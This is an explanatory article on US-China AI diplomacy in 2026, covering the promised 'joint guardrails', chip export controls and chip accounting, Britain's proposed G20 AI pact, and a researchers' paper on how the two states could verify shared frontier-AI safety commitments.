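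Trump's announcement the next day came closest to an agreed limit. He said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content, timing or application. At the Shenzhen summit he had said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Guardrails could range from shared testing advice to a cap on computing, though his other remarks make a cap seem unlikely for now.

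The two sides scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether the round took place that day or what it achieved. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The United States restricts China's computing without its agreement. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, and China objected. Enforcing such export controls requires knowing who buys or rents a chip, so it could produce some of the records needed for chip accounting. The controls could also make China less willing to share its own records.

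Britain hopes to go further when it takes over the G20 presidency from the United States. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants rich countries to agree on common AI standards at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico. Few people know what form his "pact" would take, and it would need American and Chinese support.

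Researchers from both countries have gone further than their governments. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published a twelve-author paper in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) on how the two states could check shared safety commitments. The paper discusses how to turn broad aims into concrete, checkable claims. It groups the possible checks into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which it presents as complementary. It is a research proposal and does not bind either government.

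Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more research, testing, and involvement from officials and industry. They also want the two countries to develop verification technology in a way that both can trust. Power meters would be a reasonable place to start, because the two sides could test them at one commercial data centre in each country without exposing a model or agreeing on a limit. US and Soviet visits to each other's nuclear test sites in 1988 served a similar purpose, two years before the US Senate approved the Threshold Test Ban Treaty.
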